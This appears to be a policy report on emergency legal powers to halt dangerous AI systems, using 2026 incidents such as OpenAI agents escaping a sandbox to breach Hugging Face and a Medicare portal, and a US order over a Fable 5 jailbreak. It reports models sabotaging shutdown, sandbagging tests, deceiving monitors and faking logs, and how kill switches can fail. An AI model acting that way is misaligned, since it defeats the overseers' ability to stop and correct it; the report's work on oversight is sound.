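# Emergency powers over dangerous AI systems and the balance between fast action and protection against abuse

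## What an AI emergency trigger is and why guarding it costs time

An AI emergency power is a legal authority that lets a government slow, halt or take over, at short notice, an artificial intelligence system that has become dangerous. Its drafters must decide who may use it, on what evidence, and who checks the decision. The checks are the hard part because a power without them invites abuse, but each one takes time that a real emergency may not allow.

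The companies most likely to receive an emergency order are frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the largest and most capable general-purpose models. California's 2025 transparency statute, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model.

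### What an order can require

Emergency orders can range from slowing an AI service down to shutting it off. The mildest order makes the developer slow the service by answering fewer requests per second, admitting fewer users or giving the model fewer chips. A stronger order disables one capability, so that a chatbot can still answer questions but can no longer write and run code. The next level suspends access to the model, and the strongest shuts it down outright. All four levels appear in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives. A government could also order a developer to stop training, which would cover a model that nobody outside the company has used yet.

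Step-in, the power at the top of the ladder, lets the government take over some or all control of the company or its systems. It differs in kind from the lower powers because an official who uses it on a false excuse gains control of a working model. Halting a model on a false excuse harms the company and its customers but doesn't give the official use of the model.

A milder order is not always quicker to carry out. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that someone other than the developer may have technical control of a given switch. Cutting off a single network address or chip is a narrow measure, but someone first has to identify the right one and find out who controls it. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) counts in *The Law of Stop* at least six sites at which someone could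 halt an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. These sites range from the model's output to the power supply, and different firms usually control them. If the developer stops the model from producing anything new, other software may still carry out instructions the model has already issued.

### The trigger and its two errors

A trigger is a finding that lets a government use an emergency power over an AI system or its developer. The power is unavailable until someone with authority makes that finding, even if a system has already spent hours copying itself from server to server.

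SB 53 comes close to a trigger but does not contain one. Its list of "critical safety incidents" includes loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer must report such an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But, as Perez notes, no official gains authority to interrupt the model as a result.

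Officials can get a trigger wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an order issued when no emergency exists. It may be an honest mistake, or it may rest on a pretext, as when an official cites a security flaw to punish a company or help its competitor. A missed emergency is one in which officials issue no order, or issue it too late to help.

Perez uses the escalator to show how reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. Anyone can press the red stop button at the bottom of an escalator, and an abrupt stop can make riders fall. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its buttons because officials feared pranksters. This made misuse less likely, but it also made riders less likely to use the button in an emergency. The authority put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

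Emergency orders have the same difficulty. Suppose a statute lets a minister suspend a model only after a judge has reviewed the evidence and agreed. One minister applies with logs showing that AI agents have broken out of a test environment. Another has a grudge against the developer and submits a technical memo that disguises it as a safety concern. The judge cannot tell the two apart without reading both files, so both ministers wait. If the review takes a day, the dishonest application may well fail, but the honest order takes effect a day late. The judge cannot fast-track the honest application because only the review can show which one is honest.

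Most of the argument concerns three safeguards. Court review has a judge examine the order. A vote requires a legislature, a board or a panel of officials to approve it. A proof requirement sets how strong the evidence must be, even when one official decides alone.

Each safeguard can take the form of prior review, which the government must pass before an order takes effect, or later review, which happens while the order is in force. Perez compares examples of both in American law. A workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, so the Secretary of Labor has to petition a federal district court. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, where a lawsuit is impracticable.

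Prior review delays every order, good or bad. Later review lets an order start at once, but a bad one does damage until somebody overturns it. The sixty-day limit restricts that damage, and the same idea underlies the provisional order, which takes effect immediately, is limited in scope, and ends on a fixed date unless the government justifies it to a higher standard. Later review also needs a default rule for whether an order stands or lapses if the reviewing body does not decide in time.

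### The dangers on each side

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how this problem could compound as developers delegate a growing share of AI research to AI agents. Misaligned agents could sabotage the tests that would expose the same fault in the next model, and the developer might then put that more capable model to work on the one after. Laboratory evidence that models can work against their overseers is fairly strong. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In a different benchmark, built from realistic and benign scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. These experiments show that the behaviour is possible,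 but nobody knows how often it occurs in ordinary use. Models can also deliberately underperform on tests, which complicates any requirement for proof because the system in question may have corrupted the evidence that an official needs.

Here, loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot promptly stop. Misalignment makes this more likely, though *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) stresses that people can lose control in other ways and that the literature has no settled definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a narrower definition, requiring that the system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The choice matters for an emergency trigger because a statute built on the narrow definition would give officials no grounds to act until action was nearly hopeless.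 In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The incident arguably meets the broad definition but clearly does not meet the narrow one.

The likelihood of the extreme version is disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) collects the main arguments, including Ajeya Cotra's 2022 claim that the most straightforward way to develop advanced AI probably leads to loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, before the Hugging Face intrusion, found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level needed for loss of control. It also found that experts disagree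 widely about the odds.

The other danger is power concentration, in which a small group, inside or outside government, uses AI to gain control that others can no longer check. People who want to seize or keep power have usually needed many others to carry out their orders, and some of those others refuse. AI systems that could do the work of analysts, censors or soldiers would weaken that check. An emergency power could stop a company that was using its models this way, but step-in could also give the same models to a government with the same ambition. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, so a trigger that used this definition would not cover that activity either.

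### How thin present law is

In the October 2026 version of his article, Perez surveyed forty statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI governance. He looked for three kinds of binding stop requirement: a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, and a duty to build in the capacity to halt. Seven of the forty have at least one. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

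The seven are weaker than their number suggests, because only three apply to an AI system in operation. The EU's act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but no public authority may press it. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the government with no institution behind it. Vietnam's authorities can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident, which he considers the most complete arrangement in the set. The California provision, which concerns labelling, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to mark its output as AI-made.

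The count slightly understates how often the law provides emergency powers, because thirteen of the forty instruments are state statutes on companion chatbots, which nobody would expect to contain one. Counting those statutes as one entry, as Perez does in his own chart, gives seven out of 28. Even so, no AI-specific instrument in the United States gives an authority the power to halt a running system. When the federal government acted against two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used an export-control order. The AI Kill Switch Act would create such a power, and California's governor has ordered work on a kill switch, but Feldgoise and colleagues still class these measures as proposals.

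### What has stopped harmful systems so far

Perez also studied what happens in practice when an AI system does harm. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Using the database's summary and up to eight news or other reports per incident, the models judged whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Neither model saw the other's answers. Perez settled the disagreements himself or by rules he had fixed in advance.

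Of the 1,213 incidents in which AI was central, 972 (about 80%) involved no stop. Institutions were behind most of the stops that did occur. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, agencies or executives ordered a halt in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32 cases.

In 632 of the 972 unstopped incidents, a stop was possible in principle but somebody would first have had to create the missing piece. For 506 of them that piece was legal authority, and for 126 it was technology. The balance changes sharply with the kind of harm and the kind of system:

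| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| *The same incidents by autonomy:* | | |
| Non-agentic system | 467 | 71 |
| System assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 |

The physical and agentic rows matter most for emergency powers, and in those incidents there would often have been no stop mechanism for a new legal power to use. A drafter who takes these rows seriously would pair the power to order a stop with a duty on developers to maintain a way to carry it out. However, the agentic row holds only 35 incidents, about half of its technical gaps involve vehicles, and Perez reports the breakdown as exploratory.

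The finding about missing authority is less certain than the finding that most systems were not stopped. Perez's instructions required deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms to be classed as legal gaps, and Claude cited that rule in its reasons for 331 of the 506 cases. In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five.

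The database also limits what the study can show. Its entries are mostly things that went wrong, and quiet, successful stops are less likely to make the news, so a low rate of stopping partly reflects which events get recorded. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025 xAI's Grok chatbot kept inserting a political fixation into unrelated answers despite its operators' first corrections. The database also misses wrongful stops, because it doesn't count a government shutting down a harmless model on a pretext as an AI incident. The study therefore provides evidence about missed emergencies but almost none about how often false alarms occur.

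## How quickly an AI emergency unfolds and where the time goes

How much a day of court review matters in an AI emergency depends on how long the rest of the response takes. Before a government can stop a system, somebody has to detect a problem, trace it to a particular model and company, and notify an official who has the power to act. The official then has to decide and issue an order, and whoever controls the system has to carry it out. A day of review adds little if detection takes two months, but it accounts for most of the delay if everything else takes five hours.

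Two incidents from the summer of 2026 have public timelines detailed enough to measure some of these stages. In both, OpenAI's agents got into another organisation's computers without permission. Neither led to an emergency order, but the dates show when officials could have issued one.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

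| Date (2026, UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices at about the same time |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to odd activity in a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | A second alert reveals a more serious compromise, and OpenAI takes the affected server offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
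| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI receives another alert |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
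| July 23 | OpenAI's staff report that everything running on the main model's family has shut down |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

Hugging Face reacted quickly, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. That would put detection close to the first day. Hugging Face could defend its own servers without knowing whose agents were attacking them, but a government that wanted to halt the agents would have needed to know whose they were. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. So for at least four days, officials had a report of the attack but did not know which developer to send an order to.

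Tracing took this long partly because each company held half the evidence. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert two days later concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network that was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. Once the two companies compared the right details, they had an answer within a day. An agency that received reports from both might have made the match sooner, although nobody has published when Hugging Face first saw that address.

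The longest delay arose because OpenAI did not understand signals it already had. Twenty-two days passed between the June 27 alert and the one that set off the response. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July what the agents' messages to one another meant. It also claims that the monitoring it uses on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, but the test ran without those safeguards. As developers detect problems faster, court review takes up a larger share of the response time. If better monitoring had cut detection to a few hours, a day of review would have been one of the longest stages.

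OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes to get from the July 19 alert to the first stops, and it didn't need anyone's permission. Waiting a day for a judge would have made that stage more than five times as long, but it would have added less than a tenth to the eleven and a half days since the agents had reached the internet.

How much a delay matters depends on how much harm is still to come. The intrusion at Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert, so waiting another day would have done that company little further harm. Inside OpenAI's network, the agents were still gaining access to new systems during those five and a half hours, so waiting a day could have done serious harm.

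The response dates come mainly from the companies' own accounts. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13, so their independent review does not cover the public disclosure, the tracing or the shutdown, which all came later.

### The Medicare portal

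In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

| Date (2026, Australian Eastern time) | Event | Days since access |
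|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past runs | 54 |
| September 10, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11, 2:12 pm | The agency's security staff read the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 88 |
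| September 17 | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers | 90 |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| September 24 | Australians learn of it from the Prime Minister, who is in New York | 97 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to June 18, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Time zones probably explain the difference, since the agent got in before dawn in Australia.

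Detection took up to 54 days and notification at least another 29. OpenAI had a record of the incident by August 12, but it may have detected the access sooner and waited longer to report it. The Australian government had the email for less than six of the 88 days before the portal went offline. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and a weekend then passed before staff began to check the claim. They closed the portal the same day they confirmed it. If the agency had needed a court's approval and got it in a day, the total would have risen from 88 days to 89.

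The message also took a long time to reach the people who would handle an AI emergency. OpenAI's email described a security vulnerability, and Services Australia treated it as one. A briefing for the minister called the incident low impact and said it had no regulatory implications. The AI Safety Institute heard only after an adviser in the minister's office asked whether anyone had told it, four days after the portal had closed. A statute that gives an emergency power to one office would need a rule for sending such reports to that office, because the first person to open one may mistake it for a report of an ordinary software fault.

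Part of the delay may reflect a lack of urgency, since OpenAI had found no sign of continuing access by the time it wrote. People facing a live attack might have telephoned. Albanese nevertheless told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that three months was far too long and that an email to a public inbox was unacceptable.

### What a reporting deadline can fix

SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours for the most urgent incidents. In November 2026, a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting the 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reported. A federal proposal described in *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, would allow seven days to report an incident to a federal department, which would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones.

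The Medicare dates give a rough idea of how much time these limits could save. If a similar duty had applied to OpenAI in Australia and its clock had started on August 12, a 15-day limit would have brought the report forward by two weeks, to August 27, and a 48-hour limit by nearly four weeks, to August 14. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before the clock started. SB 53 itself would not have helped much either, because its reports go to California's emergency services office and not to foreign governments.

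In the Hugging Face case, the event that starts the reporting deadline matters more than the deadline's length. OpenAI went public the day after it connected its agents to the intrusion, so even a 48-hour limit counted from that discovery would have changed nothing. If the limit had been counted from the June 27 alert, a 48-hour report would have reached officials twelve days before the intrusion began. A 15-day report would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the intrusion.

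If developers had to report every such alert, the agency receiving them could easily miss the important one or order a halt over a harmless one. On June 27, OpenAI's staff saw odd network activity during a test designed to make agents attack things, and they judged it tolerable. Large companies receive a great many alerts of that sort. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* suggests borrowing a method called indications and warning, in which intelligence analysts agree in advance which observable signs point to a coming threat. Developers and officials could use it to draw up a short list of signs to report before any harm occurs. The institute also acknowledges significant gaps in how well policymakers and researchers can anticipate loss of control, so the list would be a guess at first.

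SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face intrusion because, according to the state, the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has since asked California to expand the law's safeguards, including by adding a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That duty would address slow detection, which accounts for more of the lost time in these cases than the difference between a 15-day and a two-day reporting deadline.

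### Why carrying out an order can be slow

Conditions were favourable when OpenAI shut its models down in July, because it wanted them stopped, controlled the machines they ran on and did not have to wait for an order. Shutting down the main model's whole family still took until July 23, and OpenAI found the last version ten days after the alert. Some of this delay was probably harmless, since the last version was handling little traffic and OpenAI had blocked the test itself by July 20. Even if OpenAI had needed a court order, a court that ruled within a day would not have been the slowest part of the process.

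The task is harder when the developer cannot or will not act. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could then cut the electricity quickly within the law. A power cut is the last of six responses they describe, and each of the first five can fail for a different reason.

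| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it from networks or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
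| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or is itself compromised |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre landlords | Officials miss one of many connections, or lack a suitable legal power |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The white paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. The building may be hard to find. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the possible sites are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those used for training. Backup power on the site could also keep the computers running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. The remaining obstacles include uncertainty about which legal powers apply and which institutions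 would use them.

Colgan and colleagues base their argument on a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. In their example, a mid-sized firm runs a cyber agent on rented machines, under a licence that gives the model's original developer no control over it. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding the firm false logs. They chose a moderate danger because officials facing a threat to civilisation might ignore the legal obstacles. They also accept that cutting the power is unlikely to stop an agent that can move to other machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

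The white paper concludes that if the companies involved will not act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through a court, which has the authority to compel them. Although courts are usually seen as a source of delay, leaving out the judge would make this shutdown faster only if a statute first gave an official the same power. The white paper also criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. The Californian panel's recommendation that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down partly answers that criticism, but it would not help with copies on other firms' machines.

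An order also has to match the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that when a criminal misuses a commercial model, the company can block them by restricting access to the service or filtering their network address. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may need several broader measures at once, coordinated among different owners. Besides finding out who controls a switch, officials need to know where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption and how to verify that it worked.

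Officials could settle some of this before an emergency, for instance by keeping a current list of who controls each data centre and whom to call at night. But they can't locate a particular agent until the incident is under way. A judge could review the evidence while officials are still looking for the agent, so a day of review might add much less than a day to the response.

### Emergencies that allow months, days or hours

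How much review an emergency allows depends on how much time is left before the harm becomes irreversible, counted from when an official first has usable evidence. That can be much less time than there was when the emergency began.

An emergency that unfolds over months, such as a misaligned system slowly corrupting the safety tests of its successors, can still leave too little time for a full hearing. Months are long enough for a court to hear experts from both sides before an order takes effect, and perhaps for a legislature to vote, but most of that time may pass before staff confirm the report. If the emergency allowed 90 days and followed the Medicare timeline, the report would reach a public inbox with seven days left, and staff would confirm it with two left. A drafter who had required a full hearing because the danger was slow would have left no time to hold it.

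Carrying out a shutdown order could also use up the months available. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which players took a few months to shut down servers internationally in response to a rogue AI. By then, a highly capable system was hiding on a few computers elsewhere, and the players largely agreed that they had lost. The account is one participant's memory of a game whose rules largely determined the outcome, so it is weak evidence about how long a real shutdown would take. But it shows why a slow emergency may still need an early order.

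When the harm takes days, officials have time for at most a short review before acting. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13, and a one-day review would have taken about a third of that time even if officials had known everything at the start. A judge might have time to check whether the evidence points to the right company and whether the order goes further than it needs to. Harder questions would have to wait for a later review.

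Another reason to review an emergency order later is that early accounts of an incident change. Hugging Face's notice of July 16 reported access to limited internal data while the company was still assessing the effects on customers. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a fuller reconstruction followed on July 27, and on July 30 the company corrected its account of which outside parties had been involved. A judge ruling on July 17 would have relied in good faith on incomplete information, but two weeks later could have made a much better decision about whether an order should continue.

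If irreversible harm is only hours away, a prior review that takes a day would finish too late to prevent it. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI took about five and a half hours from an alert to its first stops, with no outside check. These figures suggest that officials facing a similar attack would have seven or eight hours for tracing, notification, a decision and any review, and only if somebody noticed the attack immediately. That might leave time for a phone call to a judge on duty, but a contested hearing would have to come after the order.

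Removing prior review may not help in the fastest emergencies. If an agent can copy itself elsewhere before any human can issue an order, the order will come too late even if no judge has to approve it. Prior review does the most harm in a narrower set of cases, where an order would arrive just in time without review but too late with it. Nobody knows how many real emergencies would be of this kind.

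The evidence is thinnest for this class. The 13 hours measure how quickly agents gained access to computers, which is a poor guide to how quickly a system could do irreversible harm to people. The METR and Redwood review found that the agents seemed mainly interested in how their test was scored, so the incident provides little evidence about a system trying to avoid shutdown. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them. No government ordered OpenAI to stop anything in either case, so the two timelines do not show how long a developer takes to obey such an order.

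## What happened when the US government acted without a set procedure

In June 2026, US officials wanted two of Anthropic's AI models offline within hours. No statute had been written for that purpose, so they used export law. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had used procurement law against Anthropic. Later in June, officials got OpenAI to delay a model without issuing an order. None of these decisions needed approval from outside the executive branch before taking effect. Only the export order resembled an emergency shutdown, but the three cases are the closest thing yet to a test of emergency powers over AI without prior review.

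### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both ran on the same underlying model, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted cyber defenders could use it. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) stopped it from helping with hacking. A broad enough jailbreak, a technique for getting around such safeguards, would have given the public the abilities Anthropic had reserved for the vetted group.

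The hours in this table come mainly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Date (2026, US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon warns officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable's safeguards |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model |
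| June 12, 1 pm | By the company's account, officials give it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's written order arrives |
| June 12, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable |
| June 23 | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| June 26 | Commerce lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the order |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

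Officials set the 90-minute deadline by telephone, before any written order existed. The deadline passed at 2:30 pm. The written order came almost three hours later and took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off its users in less than five hours. This is one of the few measurements of how quickly a developer can obey a shutdown order, although Anthropic had several hours' warning and did not resist.

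The order was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company, in private, that it needs an export licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order had no end date and would last until Commerce sent another letter changing or cancelling it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

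Access returned in stages. The June 26 letter covered only Mythos 5 and also let Anthropic's foreign employees use that model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often.

*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) sets out the terms on which Commerce lifted the order. Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of either model, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic did not meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

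### Two accounts of the bypass

Officials say they tried persuasion first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Lutnick were among those who spent about 24 hours trying to get Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Digital Today, citing Politico, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took their call after about an hour and a quarter, and that three more calls followed. A senior White House official described export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". At least five companies besides Amazon had also called officials with concerns about the model.

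The government's case also rests on how little officials could check that day. They had a report from one of the world's largest cloud companies about a model with exceptional hacking ability, and the reassurance came from the model's developer, which had a commercial interest in keeping it online. If the bypass had worked more widely than Anthropic believed, attackers could have used it all weekend. Mayer Brown, a law firm that questions the order's legal basis, still finds that the public record supported the fear of foreign military-intelligence use. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thinks there was no jailbreak but that Anthropic should have taken Fable down anyway. In his view, the White House needs the power to demand this and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency.

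Anthropic argues that the technique was narrow and the danger was not new. It had told the government several times about the planned release and says it received explicit approval. The company says the bypass consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model found a few known, minor vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. It accepted that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

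Many security experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions a normal defender would ask. Within two days, 54 security specialists had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order and commit to an open, scientific process, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 signatories by June 16. They were concerned that the order took a useful tool away from the people who find and repair flaws before attackers reach them.

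Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical question. It ran the tests itself, but anyone with access to the older models and the report could repeat them. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The order was therefore probably a false alarm, at least with regard to Amazon's report. Officials may still have issued it in good faith, because they did not have the test results on June 12.

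The day of talks also weakens the argument that there was no time for an outside check. A judge could have read Amazon's report while officials were telephoning Anthropic, without delaying the order, but no statute gave a judge that task.

### What the government never published

The government did not publish the order. Its text became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and printed it on June 16. When members of Congress questioned Commerce two days later, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) had to describe the order from press accounts and conversations with experts. Lutnick's letter listed legal authorities but gave no facts showing why the restrictions were necessary.

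Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law didn't require them to.

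No such evaluation has become public. The Atlantic Council points out that the government's criteria for restricting another model aren't public either. Baran reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency were also concerned about jailbreaks, so officials may have had classified evidence that went beyond Amazon's report. Without the evaluation, outsiders can judge the bypass but not everything officials knew about it.

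### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. The company signed a $200 million deal in July 2025 and later sought assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the Pentagon argued existing law and military policy already covered Anthropic's concerns, and that OpenAI and xAI accepted its terms.

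Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm on Friday, February 27, to agree, but the company refused. President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Neither man cited any legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine noted at the time in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026).

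Hegseth gave legal grounds on March 3, when he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that an adversary will compromise a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, or FASCSA, is broader and covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Anthropic (2026) said in its appeal brief that a formal determination dated March 3 did not reach it until March 19.

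Each statute has its own route to court (Mayer Brown, 2026), so Anthropic filed two cases. It argued in both that the Pentagon was illegally retaliating against it for its public statements.

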